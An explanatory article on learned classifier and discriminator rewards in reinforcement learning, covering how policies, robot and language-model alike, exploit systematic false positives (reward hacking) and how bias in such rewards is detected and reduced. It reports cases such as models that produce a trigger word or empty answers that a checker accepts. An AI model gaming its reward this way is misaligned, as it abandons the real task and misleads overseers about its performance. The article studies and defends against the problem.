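# Classifier rewards learned from demonstrations: how policies exploit them and how to detect their bias

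## What a classifier reward is

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train an agent, such as a robot arm, a game-playing program or a language model. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, moves to a new state and receives a number called the reward. It chooses actions using a rule called its policy, which is now usually a neural network. A rollout is one recorded run of a policy from start to end. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward in its rollouts.

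The theory treats the reward as given, but in practice somebody has to write it. If the reward contains errors, a policy can gain reward through them instead of by doing the task, which is usually called exploitation or reward hacking. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) repeats a textbook example: a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns reward for picking up dirt can earn more by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. Even a correct reward can be hard to compute. A robot that works from camera images has no variable for "the book is on the shelf". *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists what engineers have built to get such information, including thermal cameras to track liquids and accelerometers to read the state of a door. According to the same paper, users often find it easier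 to judge whether an outcome is a success than to write a program that judges it.

Examples can replace the program. A demonstration is a recorded run by an expert, human or machine, used as an example of the intended behaviour. The most direct way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to copy the expert's action in each recorded state. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that cloning tends to need a lot of data because an error takes the policy to a state that the demonstrations do not cover, where further errors are more likely. The alternative is to learn a reward from the examples and use reinforcement learning to train the policy on that reward. A classifier reward is based on the output of a classifier, a network that outputs the probability that its input belongs to some class. The classifier is trained to recognise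 expert-like or successful behaviour, and its output determines the policy's reward. The starting policy is the policy before reinforcement learning on this reward begins.

### Success classifiers and discriminators

A success classifier is trained on labeled states, often images, to distinguish completed tasks from uncompleted ones. *PAKT* (2026), a method for teaching robots by hand-guiding them, uses a typical procedure. An operator steers the robot through short runs and holds down a button while the task counts as done. Frames recorded while the button is held become positive examples and the rest become negatives, which gives about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives per task. The operators deliberately include near misses, such as a memory module only partly inserted in its slot.

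A discriminator separates the expert's demonstrations from the policy's own rollouts. Nobody labels anything as a success or a failure, since the label is simply where the data came from. Ho and Ermon introduced this kind of reward with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). The method repeats a short loop:

1. Run the current policy and record its rollouts.
2. Adjust the discriminator a little, so that it better separates those rollouts from the demonstrations.
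3. Adjust the policy a little, towards behaviour that the discriminator classes as the expert's.

The idea comes from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues trained an image generator against a classifier that separated its output from real images. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks with known true cost functions, so they could check the policies independently of the discriminator. On most of the harder tasks, the policies almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, whatever the number of demonstrations.

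### The discriminator's optimum

From here on, D is the probability of "expert" or, for a success classifier, of "success". Papers differ on whether D is high for the expert or for the policy, and some use both conventions within a page. In Ho and Ermon's paper, D is high for the policy, and the policy minimises log D. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) prints that objective and then discusses the reward −log(1 − D), which makes sense only if D is high for the expert. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) does the same. A programmer who implemented both formulas as printed would reward the policy for being easy to tell from the expert.

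With D as the probability of "expert", the discriminator's loss is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a two-class classifier:

L(D) = −E_expert[log D(s, a)] − E_policy[log(1 − D(s, a))]

Here s is a state, a is an action, E_expert is an average over the demonstrations, and E_policy is an average over the policy's rollouts. The first term grows when D is low on something the expert did, and the second grows when D is high on something the policy did. GAIL trains the discriminator to lower L and the policy to raise it. The full objective also has an optional bonus for randomness in the policy, which Ho and Ermon used on only one of their nine tasks.

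To find the best possible D, take a single state-action pair. Let p_expert be its share of the expert's visits and p_policy its share of the policy's. (The full table of such shares for a policy is its occupancy measure.) The pair contributes

−p_expert log D − p_policy log(1 − D)

to the loss. If D can take any value at each pair separately, it is enough to minimise each contribution by itself. The derivative with respect to D is −p_expert/D + p_policy/(1 − D). Setting it to zero gives p_expert(1 − D) = p_policy D, and therefore

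D = p_expert / (p_expert + p_policy)

The contribution is convex in D, so this is a minimum. Goodfellow and colleagues proved the result for generated images, and *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) writes out the derivative.

Suppose that a state takes 30% of the expert's visits and 10% of the policy's. The optimal D there is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. With natural logarithms, the state then contributes 0.225 to the loss, compared with 0.277 for D = 0.5 and 0.262 for D = 0.9. The odds, 0.75 to 0.25, are 3 to 1, the same as the ratio of expert to policy visits. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) treats the discriminator as an estimator of that ratio, and the formula that converts it into a reward as a separate choice. The optimal value of 0.75 assumes that expert and policy data have equal weight in the loss. With three policy samples for every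 expert sample, it would be 0.30 / (0.30 + 3 × 0.10) = 0.5.

Nothing in the formula refers to the task, so D measures resemblance to the expert rather than success at the task. Suppose instead that the state is the finished task, with the book on the shelf, and that a policy that has become faster than the expert spends 30% of its visits there, against the expert's 10%. The optimal D is now 0.25, so even a perfectly fitted discriminator gives the policy a low score for finishing early. Xu and Denil object to the GAIL objective on related grounds, because in most applications the aim is to complete the demonstrated task and imitation is only the means. *TAD* (2026), a method for training robot policies from a teacher's recorded runs, also separates the learned proxy from the intended objective.

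The formula also doesn't determine D in states that neither the expert nor the policy has visited. Both shares are zero there, so these states add nothing to the loss, whatever D is. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator does not need to be defined there. A neural network still outputs a number for these states, but it extrapolates that number from other states, and the loss does nothing to make it sensible.

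If imitation succeeds completely, the two shares are equal and D is 0.5 everywhere. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reusable reward because at the optimum it no longer distinguishes one action from another. In practice, training may not reach that optimum. Xu and Denil argue that once the policy behaves much like the expert, the discriminator can tell the two data sources apart only by something else, such as the lighting in the images. A spurious feature is a property like this, which separates the training examples but is unrelated to the task.

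The same algebra applies to a success classifier, with labelled successes and failures in place of expert and policy data. D then estimates the fraction of a state's labelled examples that are successes. Because the labels are based on outcomes, resembling the positive examples is closer to achieving the task. Fixed labels also do not push D towards 0.5 as the policy improves. However, D is still just as unreliable in unvisited regions.

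### Frozen and refitted rewards

A frozen reward stays fixed while the policy trains against it. The *PAKT* classifier is frozen. Its operators collect the images first, train the classifier, and then use it only to compute rewards. A refitted reward keeps learning from new data as the policy changes. GAIL, for example, updates its discriminator in every round.

Success classifiers are often frozen and discriminators are refitted by design, but some methods combine features of both. VICE, a method by Fu, Singh and colleagues, uses examples of finished outcomes as positives, so the expert has to show only the result, not how to reach it. It uses the states that the current policy visits as negatives and refits the classifier on them throughout training.

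One experiment compared VICE with a frozen classifier trained to separate the same kind of success states from states visited by a random policy. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. It ended an average of 2.71 from the goal with the frozen classifier, hardly any progress, and 0.64 with VICE. The final distances were 0.25 and 0.09 in a task of pushing an object, and 0.35 and 0.20 in a maze. Each condition had only five runs, however, and in the maze the spread was larger than the difference. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of refitting, because VICE uses a discriminator of a special form and a random policy supplies poor negatives, with few of the near misses that the *PAKT* operators collect on purpose. I therefore read the result as evidence against a frozen classifier trained on negatives from a random policy, and as weaker evidence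 against frozen classifiers in general.

Refitting helps because it supplies data from the regions the policy visits. When the policy enters a region that no demonstration covers, p_policy there rises above zero while p_expert stays at zero, so the optimal D falls to 0. However, refitting also changes the reward during training, and the reward has to keep up with the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how, with a single discriminator update per policy step, the discriminator lags behind the policy and the reward becomes noisy and open to exploitation.

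### From intention to classifier

The policy's reward is an indirect measure of what a person wants. The expert's actions stand in for the person's intention, the recording stands in for those actions, and what the classifier learned stands in for the recording.

The expert's behaviour may fall short of what the person wants. Kostrikov and colleagues describe the human demonstrations they collected in virtual reality as noisy and possibly suboptimal, and a discriminator treats a fumble in a demonstration as expert behaviour. Even when the behaviour is flawless, many rewards explain it equally well. Suppose Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, and we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards. Over a long rollout, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ of the first state, which no action can change. The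 best policy therefore stays the same, so we cannot tell from demonstrations which reward the expert had in mind.

*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) states that this ambiguity remains even when the expert's policy and the environment are fully known. It also argues that the ambiguity does little harm to imitation, since a reward altered in this way still gives the same differences in value between policies. That argument holds while the environment stays the same, but Fu, Luo and Levine show that if the effects of actions change, the altered reward can favour different behaviour from the original.

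Camera recordings of demonstrations omit how hard the gripper presses and include details irrelevant to the task, such as the light in the room. Labeling can also introduce errors. If a *PAKT* operator pressed the button half a second early, frames of an unfinished insertion would enter the training set as successes.

Finally, the reward depends on how the classifier generalises. Camera images almost never show the same state twice, so a network cannot count visits to each state and divide, as in the worked example. It has to extrapolate from limited data, and using any feature that separates the two classes lowers the loss, whether or not the person cares about that feature. *Robometer* (2026) reports a failure that looks like this in RoboReward, a model that scores robot behaviour on a scale up to 5 and is not strictly a two-class classifier. In cluttered scenes, RoboReward often gave a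 5 while the robot was handling objects other than the target bowl.

We can call such a score an error only if we know the true outcome, which is whether the robot did the intended task, measured independently of the learned reward. A false positive is a failed run that the classifier accepts, like the wrong object with the top score. A false negative is a successful run that the classifier rejects, like the early finish with D = 0.25. Which runs are accepted depends on the chosen cut-off. The *Robometer* experiments count a run as a success when the predicted probability at the last step exceeds 0.6. Errors that lean systematically in one direction are a bias in the classifier's outputs, which is distinct from a bias in the formula that turns D into a reward.

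Both definitions refer to the true outcome, not the training labels, so a classifier that fits its training data perfectly can still produce either error if those labels are wrong. Exploitation comes from false positives because, as Singh and colleagues point out, the policy is explicitly trying to reach states with a high predicted probability of success.

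## How a policy exploits false positives

A policy can exploit a classifier without any information about how the classifier works, as long as it receives a reward for each thing it tries. Most training algorithms repeat some version of these steps:

1. Run the policy several times. Its choices are partly random, so the rollouts differ.
2. Compute the learned reward of each rollout.
3. Subtract the average reward. The difference is the rollout's advantage.
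4. Make the actions in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely, and the actions in the others less likely.

None of these steps uses the true outcome, so a failed rollout that the classifier accepts changes the policy in the same way as a success with the same score. If the classifier accepted the failure by chance, similar rollouts will mostly score low in later rounds and the effect fades. But if it accepts that kind of failure every time, training keeps rewarding the failure, which becomes more common with each round. The policy therefore drifts towards failures that the classifier consistently accepts and that receive more reward than doing the task.

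*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of the automatic checkers that reward language models, uses terms that apply to any classifier reward. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the behaviour succeeded, and systematic if it also depends on another property of the behaviour, such as the format of an answer. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce the property that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it.

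### A worked example

Suppose a robot has to put a book on a shelf, and its policy has two behaviours. Behaviour A is a real attempt, which succeeds 60% of the time. In behaviour B, the robot holds the book up in front of the shelf, which looks like a finished task in the camera image but never is one. The classifier accepts 90% of successes, 5% of A's failures and 95% of B's rollouts. An accepted rollout earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, so the average rewards are

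A: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.56

B: 0.95

Training therefore makes B more likely. As B takes over, the learned reward rises while the true success rate and the classifier's accuracy both fall:

| B's share of rollouts | Learned reward | True success rate | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.564 | 59.4% | 91.1% |
| 10% | 0.599 | 54.0% | 83.3% |
| 50% | 0.755 | 30.0% | 48.5% |
| 100% | 0.950 | 0% | 5.0% |

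Testing the classifier on rollouts from the starting policy, 1% of which show behaviour B, gives an accuracy of about 91%. Once the policy has moved to B, the same classifier is right 5% of the time because the behaviour it has to judge has changed.

Policy A would earn less than B even if it succeeded at the task every time. The classifier rejects a tenth of successes, so a perfect A would earn only 0.90. With no false negatives, it would earn 1.00 and beat B. False negatives can therefore help make a false positive worth exploiting.

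A high false-positive rate on B is also not enough by itself to make the classifier exploitable, because A's success rate under the starting policy matters too. If the classifier accepted half of B's rollouts, B would earn 0.50, less than A's 0.56, and training would move the policy away from B. But if the starting policy were weaker and A succeeded only 30% of the time, A would earn 0.305, and training would move the policy toward B.

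Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, derive how fast such a shift happens in a simplified model of training. The policy stores one number per behaviour, its logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the behaviours share no features, the logit of behaviour y grows at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the current probability of y, r(y) is its learned reward and V is the average learned reward. With B at 1% of rollouts, its advantage is 0.95 − 0.564 = 0.386, but the factor π(B) cuts the rate to about 0.004. At 50%, the advantage is only 0.195, yet the rate is about 0.098, or 25 times as high. The learned reward therefore hardly moves at first and then climbs quickly. If B starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, the same equation gives it about nine times as long to reach half of the rollouts. Rarity delays exploitation in this model without preventing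 it. A real policy learns from a limited number of rollouts, however, and may never try a rare behaviour at all.

Overall error rates would not warn the engineer either. With B at 1%, the classifier accepts about 7% of all failures and rejects 10% of successes. Imagine another classifier with the same two rates, but whose false positives fall at random on all failures alike. B would earn 0.07 and A about 0.57, so training would get rid of B. Gupta and Joshi give the general formula. When the errors depend only on the true outcome, the expected reward is

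ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × r*

where r* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ is the false-negative rate. The first term is the same for every rollout, so it disappears when training subtracts the average. That leaves the true reward multiplied by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which is about 0.83 here. As long as J is positive, random errors weaken the signal but it still points towards the task.

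### Which error does more harm

Researchers have compared false positives and false negatives by adding or correcting each kind of error separately. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) added random errors to the reward for a robot arm, whose true reward was positive when it came close enough to a target position. One version turned negative rewards into positive ones with a fixed probability, and another turned positive rewards into negative ones. The arm still learned the task with a very high false-negative rate, but its performance dropped sharply as the false-positive rate rose.

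Lin and colleagues explain the difference this way: a false positive encourages the agent to return to the wrong state, whereas after a false negative it can still earn rewards in other goal states. This explanation fits a repeatable error better than a random flip, which doesn't reliably reward any particular state. The number of errors may matter more. If the arm is at the target in 1 of every 100 steps, a false-positive rate of 10% produces about ten false rewards for each true one, while a false-negative rate of 10% removes only one true reward in ten.

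The training algorithm also used goal relabelling, which treats some recorded movements as if the position the arm reached had been the target. This supplies extra positive examples and probably made the false negatives easier to tolerate. Lin and colleagues later built a reward that relies on relabelling. The reward is positive only when the observation exactly matches the goal observation, so it has no false positives and a huge number of false negatives. With relabelling, it performed about as well as a reward that used the true state. This is good evidence that a learner can cope with extreme false negatives if it has another source of positive examples.

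Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied systematic errors, which they tied to particular places. The rewards came from vision-language models, networks that process both images and text. Such a model rewards an agent for how closely its recorded behaviour matches a written instruction. They began with an error-free version of one of these rewards and made two variants. The false-negative variant removed a set percentage of the rewarded states. The false-positive variant rewarded every subgoal but added a one-time reward of 0.1 at locations that covered the same percentage of the map. The false positives reduced agents' performance more than the false negatives did.

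Here too, equal percentages do not mean equal numbers of errors, since a map usually has far more locations than subgoals. But each false reward was small and an agent could collect it only once, which limited how much it could gain by exploiting them. The result supports the claim that false positives do more harm than false negatives, but we cannot infer from it how much more harm each one does.

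The same paper tested two vision-language rewards, without adding artificial errors, in three game environments. In all three, agents trained with either reward scored lower than agents trained with the same basic algorithm and only the game's own reward. In Minigrid, a navigation task, agents with the vision-language rewards scored 12.4 and 19.4, compared with 24.9 for the basic algorithm and 55.5 for an agent with a bonus for exploring new states. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs. The Minigrid result is harder to attribute to false positives, because the rewards there also missed many real successes.

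Huang and colleagues then made the rewards stricter. The new version gives a reward only once, requires a high similarity score and gives smaller rewards for instructions that it detects too often. It produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. The change raised the weaker Minigrid score from 12.4 to 37.5 but lowered the score in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, from 9.40 to 7.95. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose tasks with extremely sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

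In self-rewarding training, the reward errors come from the policy's own answers. A language model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on arithmetic problems and used the correct answers to fix selected rewards during training. With no fixes, the model reached a test accuracy of 57.6%. Fixing a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the false positives raised this to 66.6%, 75.4% or 83.1%, respectively, and fixing all of them raised it to 96.0%. Fixing every false negative gave 74.8%, about the same as fixing 30% of the false positives.

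Correcting false positives and correcting false negatives have different effects. Suppose five of ten answers agree on a wrong result, two are right and three are wrong in other ways. The five in the majority are false positives and the two right ones are false negatives. If we correct only the false positives, all ten answers earn 0, so none has an advantage and the policy learns nothing from the question. If we correct only the false negatives, the right answers and the wrong majority all earn 1, so training still reinforces the wrong result.

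The example also shows that this comparison is uneven. When the majority answer is wrong, right answers can never outnumber it, so there are usually more false positives than false negatives, and correcting all the false positives repairs more rewards. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment in the same paper. They started from correct rewards, added artificial errors and kept the total amount of error constant. Final performance rose as they shifted the errors from false positives towards false negatives. For the same total, errors that followed the policy's own predictions did substantially more harm than errors independent of the policy.

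The rule that false positives do more harm than false negatives therefore holds in a matched comparison, at least for arithmetic. With random errors, though, the difference can be small. Gupta and Joshi report a code-writing experiment by Rad and colleagues in which the model scored 20.8 with error-free rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Both error mixes lowered the score by several points, but the two results differed by only 1.4.

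### Errors that a policy cannot exploit

The differences are much larger between errors that a policy can trigger and errors that it can't. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic answers accepted any response with a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% in error-free training to 0.6%. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, for the same reason that B loses to A when the classifier accepts only half of B's rollouts. Across these tests, the loss of accuracy increased with the trigger's advantage multiplied by how often the starting policy produced it. The same two factors appear in the rate that Shang and colleagues derived.

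Chance also affects whether a policy finds an error. In a study by Li and colleagues, included in the survey, a language model judged answers to math problems, and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed. The policies in those runs mostly produced empty answers, which the judge accepted. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a reward has no exploitable errors.

Other false positives inflate the learned reward without the policy learning to produce more of them. Unit tests, small programs that check whether code gives the expected results, often miss mistakes. In an experiment by Zhang, also in the survey, weak unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on separate problems almost unchanged. The false positives did not become more common over 800 training steps. These errors are systematic, since the same faulty program passes every time, but the policy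 apparently had no general way to produce incorrect programs that pass. In such cases, the learned reward overstates how good the policy is but does little other harm.

Shang and colleagues identify two more kinds of error that are usually benign. One is a wrong reward that is still below the starting policy's average. If the average is 0.56 and a failure earns 0.20 when it should earn 0, its advantage is negative and training still discourages the failure. This protection is weaker for a poor starting policy, whose average reward is low. The other kind is a wrong reward for behaviour that the starting policy almost never produces. The proof that this second kind is harmless covers only a fixed length of training, and the probability below which the behaviour must fall shrinks exponentially as that length grows. The proof is therefore compatible with the slow rise of B.

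Some reward errors can help training. In one simulation, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre output has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the mediocre output is much more likely at the start, training concentrates on it and stalls, because the advantages are close to zero once nearly every rollout is mediocre. If the mediocre output is wrongly given a reward of −1 instead, the policy moves directly to the best output. For a success classifier, rejecting a nearly finished task may therefore be better than giving it partial credit.

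Shang and colleagues tested this idea on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to follow two instructions in each answer. When following each instruction earned half a point, the model sometimes learned only the easier one. In those cases, a reward given only for following both could teach it both. This happened when the model started out much better at one instruction than the other. In some other cases with such a gap, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the starting gap does not determine which reward is better.

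The theory was also used to predict which reward models (learned scorers of text) would train a language model best. The resulting measure ignores a ranking error if the worse output still scores below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four language models, it usually predicted the results better than ordinary ranking accuracy, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The categories help explain why an error did harm, but so far they are a poor guide to choosing a reward in advance.

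False negatives can also harm training. In one surveyed study, a model trained with a rule-based checker scored 51.82, compared with 54.46 after the researchers repaired the checker's false negatives. Besides slowing learning, systematic false negatives can limit or change what a policy learns. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levels off when a checker rejects every correct answer in some domain, and that a policy whose checker rejected English learned to solve the task by answering in Chinese.

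False negatives do the most harm when successes are rare. If the starting policy succeeds in 1% of rollouts and the classifier rejects 90% of successes, only about one rollout in a thousand earns a reward for succeeding. Training can then fail because almost all rollouts get the same reward, even though the policy has no false positives to exploit.

### Exploitation or a weak signal

The true success rate alone is not enough to distinguish this kind of failure from exploitation, because the policy fails the task in both cases. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by comparing true success with perceived success. SOLE-R1 is a vision-language model that watches a robot, describes in words what has changed and estimates progress on a scale from −100 to 100. Although it is not a two-class classifier, a policy can exploit its errors in the same way. Perceived success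 is the highest progress estimate in a run, averaged over runs, and true success is the highest true reward, averaged in the same way. High perceived success with low true success indicates exploitation. If both are low, the policy has failed without exploiting the reward, and the likely cause is a signal too weak or too noisy to learn from.

The experiments covered 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot. Each policy began with random actions and learned only from the model's estimates, without demonstrations or true rewards. Policies trained with SOLE-R1 reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. When GPT-5 or the Gemini models supplied the reward, policies failed mainly by exploiting it. In most of SOLE-R1's failures, both perceived and true success were low.

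In many of those cases, SOLE-R1's estimates also correlated poorly with the true reward during the run. The robot hovered near an object or tapped a handle repeatedly while the estimate stayed low. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause:

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
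| Cannot tell the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relies on appearances that suggest success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reports a success that did not happen | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

With so few rollouts, the smaller differences mean little. The gap between 9% and 35% or more in false reports of success is large enough to take seriously, and it matches the pattern of exploitation. For example, the general-purpose models treated a gripper close to an object as a grasp, or a blocked view as a lift. SOLE-R1 tended to give low estimates when the view was unclear. This leaves less to exploit, but it also withholds reward from the near misses that a policy has to go through early in training.

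When Schroeder and colleagues trained SOLE-R1 without the written reasoning, its estimates became flatter and noisier, and more policies failed for lack of a signal. When they instead removed the realistic failures from its training videos, leaving only near-expert runs and artificially reversed clips, exploitation increased substantially. Policies earned reward by hovering near the target object or lining it up without finishing the task.

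SOLE-R1's developers ran the comparison themselves, and it does not cover later versions of GPT or Gemini. Low perceived success also does not prove that a reward has no errors, because a policy that never gets past its first random movements has hardly searched for them. The 24 solved tasks are stronger evidence, because the policies improved a great deal under SOLE-R1's reward and still ended up doing the task.

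## Choosing expert and non-expert examples

A classifier learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones. For the robot that has to put a book on a shelf, the positives might show the book on the shelf, and the negatives might show the arm moving at random while the book lies on the table. The book's height then separates the two sets perfectly, but a classifier that relies on height will also accept a book held up in front of the shelf. If the negatives also include books held up like this, height no longer separates the sets, and the classifier has to use something closer to the task, such as whether the gripper has let go.

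*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 methods that use large pretrained models to judge robot behaviour. It concludes that a success classifier can reject only the kinds of failed ending that appear in its negative examples. To reject a book placed on the wrong shelf, the classifier needs negative examples that show books on wrong shelves, or some other way to check the result against the instruction.

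### Where the negatives come from

Random behaviour is the easiest source of non-expert examples, since it needs neither a person nor a trained policy. But, as in the comparison with VICE, it supplies few near misses, so most failures of a purposeful policy are unlike any of the non-expert examples.

Discriminators are trained on the current policy's rollouts as negatives because these contain the failures the policy is making now. Early in training, these rollouts can be too easy to recognise. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes this problem for a discriminator that compares a simulated character's movements with recorded ones. The discriminator soon separates the two perfectly and outputs 0 for everything the policy does, so a slightly better attempt gets no more reward than a bad one. Late in training, many of the policy's rollouts are successes but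 are still labelled as negatives.

Failures that a person has labelled avoid this mistake and can include near misses, but they cover only what somebody thought to stage or what earlier policies happened to do. *Robometer* points out that reward models often have to score failures unlike their training data, for example when a policy is exploring. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment, CriticHack, in which training against a frozen learned reward raised both the success rate and the number of wrong-object failures.

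The format of these failure examples also matters. *Position* (2026) argues that reward models need more recordings of bad robot behaviour, and compares three ways of adding failures to the prompt of GVL, which uses a vision-language model to score a robot's progress. Written descriptions of failures did little or nothing to improve how well the scores matched human preferences. Videos of real failures helped with the simpler kinds of bad behaviour. Failures with detailed reward labels produced the largest gains, especially where the problem was careless or unsafe execution.

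Failure examples can be made by altering recordings of successes, without recording anything new. A video of a robot picking up a cup becomes a failure if the instruction changes to "open the drawer", or if the video stops before the robot reaches the cup. *Robometer* pairs videos with other tasks' instructions and also plays successful videos backwards. These examples train a classifier to check the instruction and the progress made, but every frame still comes from a competent run, so they may never show a cup slipping out of the gripper or a gripper closing beside the handle.

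### Recognising the recordings instead of the task

Collecting more of the policy's own rollouts does not help if something irrelevant separates them from the demonstrations. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) found a clear case of this with a simulated arm that learned from camera images to lift a block. A person controlled the arm to record 100 demonstrations. GAIL could learn the task when the block lay alone on the table, at least with a change to how long its episodes ran, but failed when two more blocks lay nearby.

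The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of each demonstration. The policy's episodes began with the blocks elsewhere, so the discriminator could identify the source of an image without using the arm's behaviour. Żołna and colleagues checked this with 25 new demonstrations of the same task. The discriminator's output approached 1 for the demonstrations it had trained on but was below 0.5 for the new ones, so it classed successful human runs as the policy's. GAIL also did much better when they started the policy's training episodes from the block positions in the demonstrations. This is good evidence that the positions had caused the failure.

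A discriminator like this gives the policy almost nothing to learn from, because no action can change where the blocks started. To test the extreme case, the researchers gave every expert frame a constant reward of 1 and every policy frame a reward of 0. On the simple lifting task, the policy still reached about half of TRAIL's reward, presumably because the training algorithm also learned from stored demonstrations. With the extra blocks, it scored less than 5 out of 200.

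Randomly varying the images' brightness, contrast and cropping, a common way to reduce memorising, was necessary for all the discriminators, but GAIL still failed with it. The researchers also point out that a discriminator needs the block positions in the image to detect whether the arm has lifted the right block. Limiting what it can learn in general may therefore weaken the useful signal as well as the spurious one.

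### How TRAIL removes the difference

Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning (TRAIL) uses two constraining sets, one of expert images and one of policy images, to define which differences the discriminator should ignore. The images are chosen so that only spurious features can separate the two sets. TRAIL uses the first 10 frames of each episode, when the arm has hardly moved. If the discriminator can separate expert frames from policy frames this early, it must be using features irrelevant to the task, such as the other blocks or the colour of the gripper.

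In each update, the discriminator maximises

G(expert frames, policy frames) − I × G(early expert frames, early policy frames)

where G adds up log D over the expert frames and log(1 − D) over the policy frames. This is the usual discriminator objective, written so that higher is better. I is 1 if the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly, and 0 otherwise.

The minus sign reverses the objective for the early frames. If D is 0.9 for an early expert frame, that frame adds −log 0.9 = 0.11 to the total. Lowering D to 0.5 would raise this to 0.69, so training pushes the discriminator towards uncertainty. Without the condition on accuracy, the discriminator could keep increasing the total by swapping the expert and non-expert labels on early frames, which would require the same spurious feature. The method works only if the discriminator also learns to ignore such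 features in later frames. It probably does for block positions and gripper colour, because these look much the same throughout an episode. TRAIL's discriminator did give similar scores to old and new demonstrations.

The closest comparison to TRAIL is a version of GAIL that lacks only the constraining sets. Both end an episode early once the discriminator's score has stayed above that episode's median for 10 steps, so that fewer successes are used as negative examples. Over the first 12 hours of training, the best average reward on the plain lifting task was about 165 for this version of GAIL and 155 for TRAIL. With the extra blocks, it was about 30 for GAIL and 180 for TRAIL. The constraint therefore made a large difference only when the discriminator had something spurious to learn. However, TRAIL scored only about 10 with the extra blocks when the random image changes were removed, so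 the constraint does not replace those changes.

TRAIL also reached expert-level performance on four tasks with no deliberately added spurious feature, while standard GAIL failed on them. When the demonstrations showed a gripper of a different colour, TRAIL still learned to lift the block and did better than the expert. TRAIL worked well with 1 to 20 early frames, but performance gradually fell with more, presumably because later frames show some of the task.

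Early frames don't contain every spurious difference. If the human operator moves the arm jerkily and the policy moves it smoothly, that difference appears only after the arm starts moving. Constraining sets of random behaviour, recorded in both the expert's and the policy's set-up, worked about as well as early frames, but they would also miss a difference in the operator's style. All these experiments used simulated arms.

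### Later cases and another remedy

*KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) applied GAIL to Klask, a table game in which each player moves a peg with a magnet under the board. The expert policy never commanded more than 0.2 metres per second in either direction. The GAIL policy could command up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps, so a discriminator could identify it by speed alone, however well it played.

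The policy learned to stay passively near the centre. To see what the discriminator had learned, the researchers varied only the distance between peg and ball. The discriminator consistently scored positions closer to the ball as more expert-like, but its output changed only from 0.50 to 0.52. Sohm and colleagues say that the difference in speed between the expert and the policy may explain the poor result, but that they have not established this. If the discriminator had made full use of speed, its overall accuracy would probably have been higher than 55–60%. However, the researchers paused its training whenever it became too accurate on the policy's data, which may have kept that figure down. Giving the expert and the policy the same speed limit would show whether the difference in speed caused the poor result.

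*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) takes a different approach, which requires data from several settings, such as demonstrations by different experts. A spurious feature may indicate the expert in one setting but not in another. The paper adds a penalty that measures how much the discriminator's loss in each setting would change if its raw output were slightly rescaled. The penalty is small only when the same scale suits every setting, which discourages the discriminator from using features whose link to the expert varies between settings.

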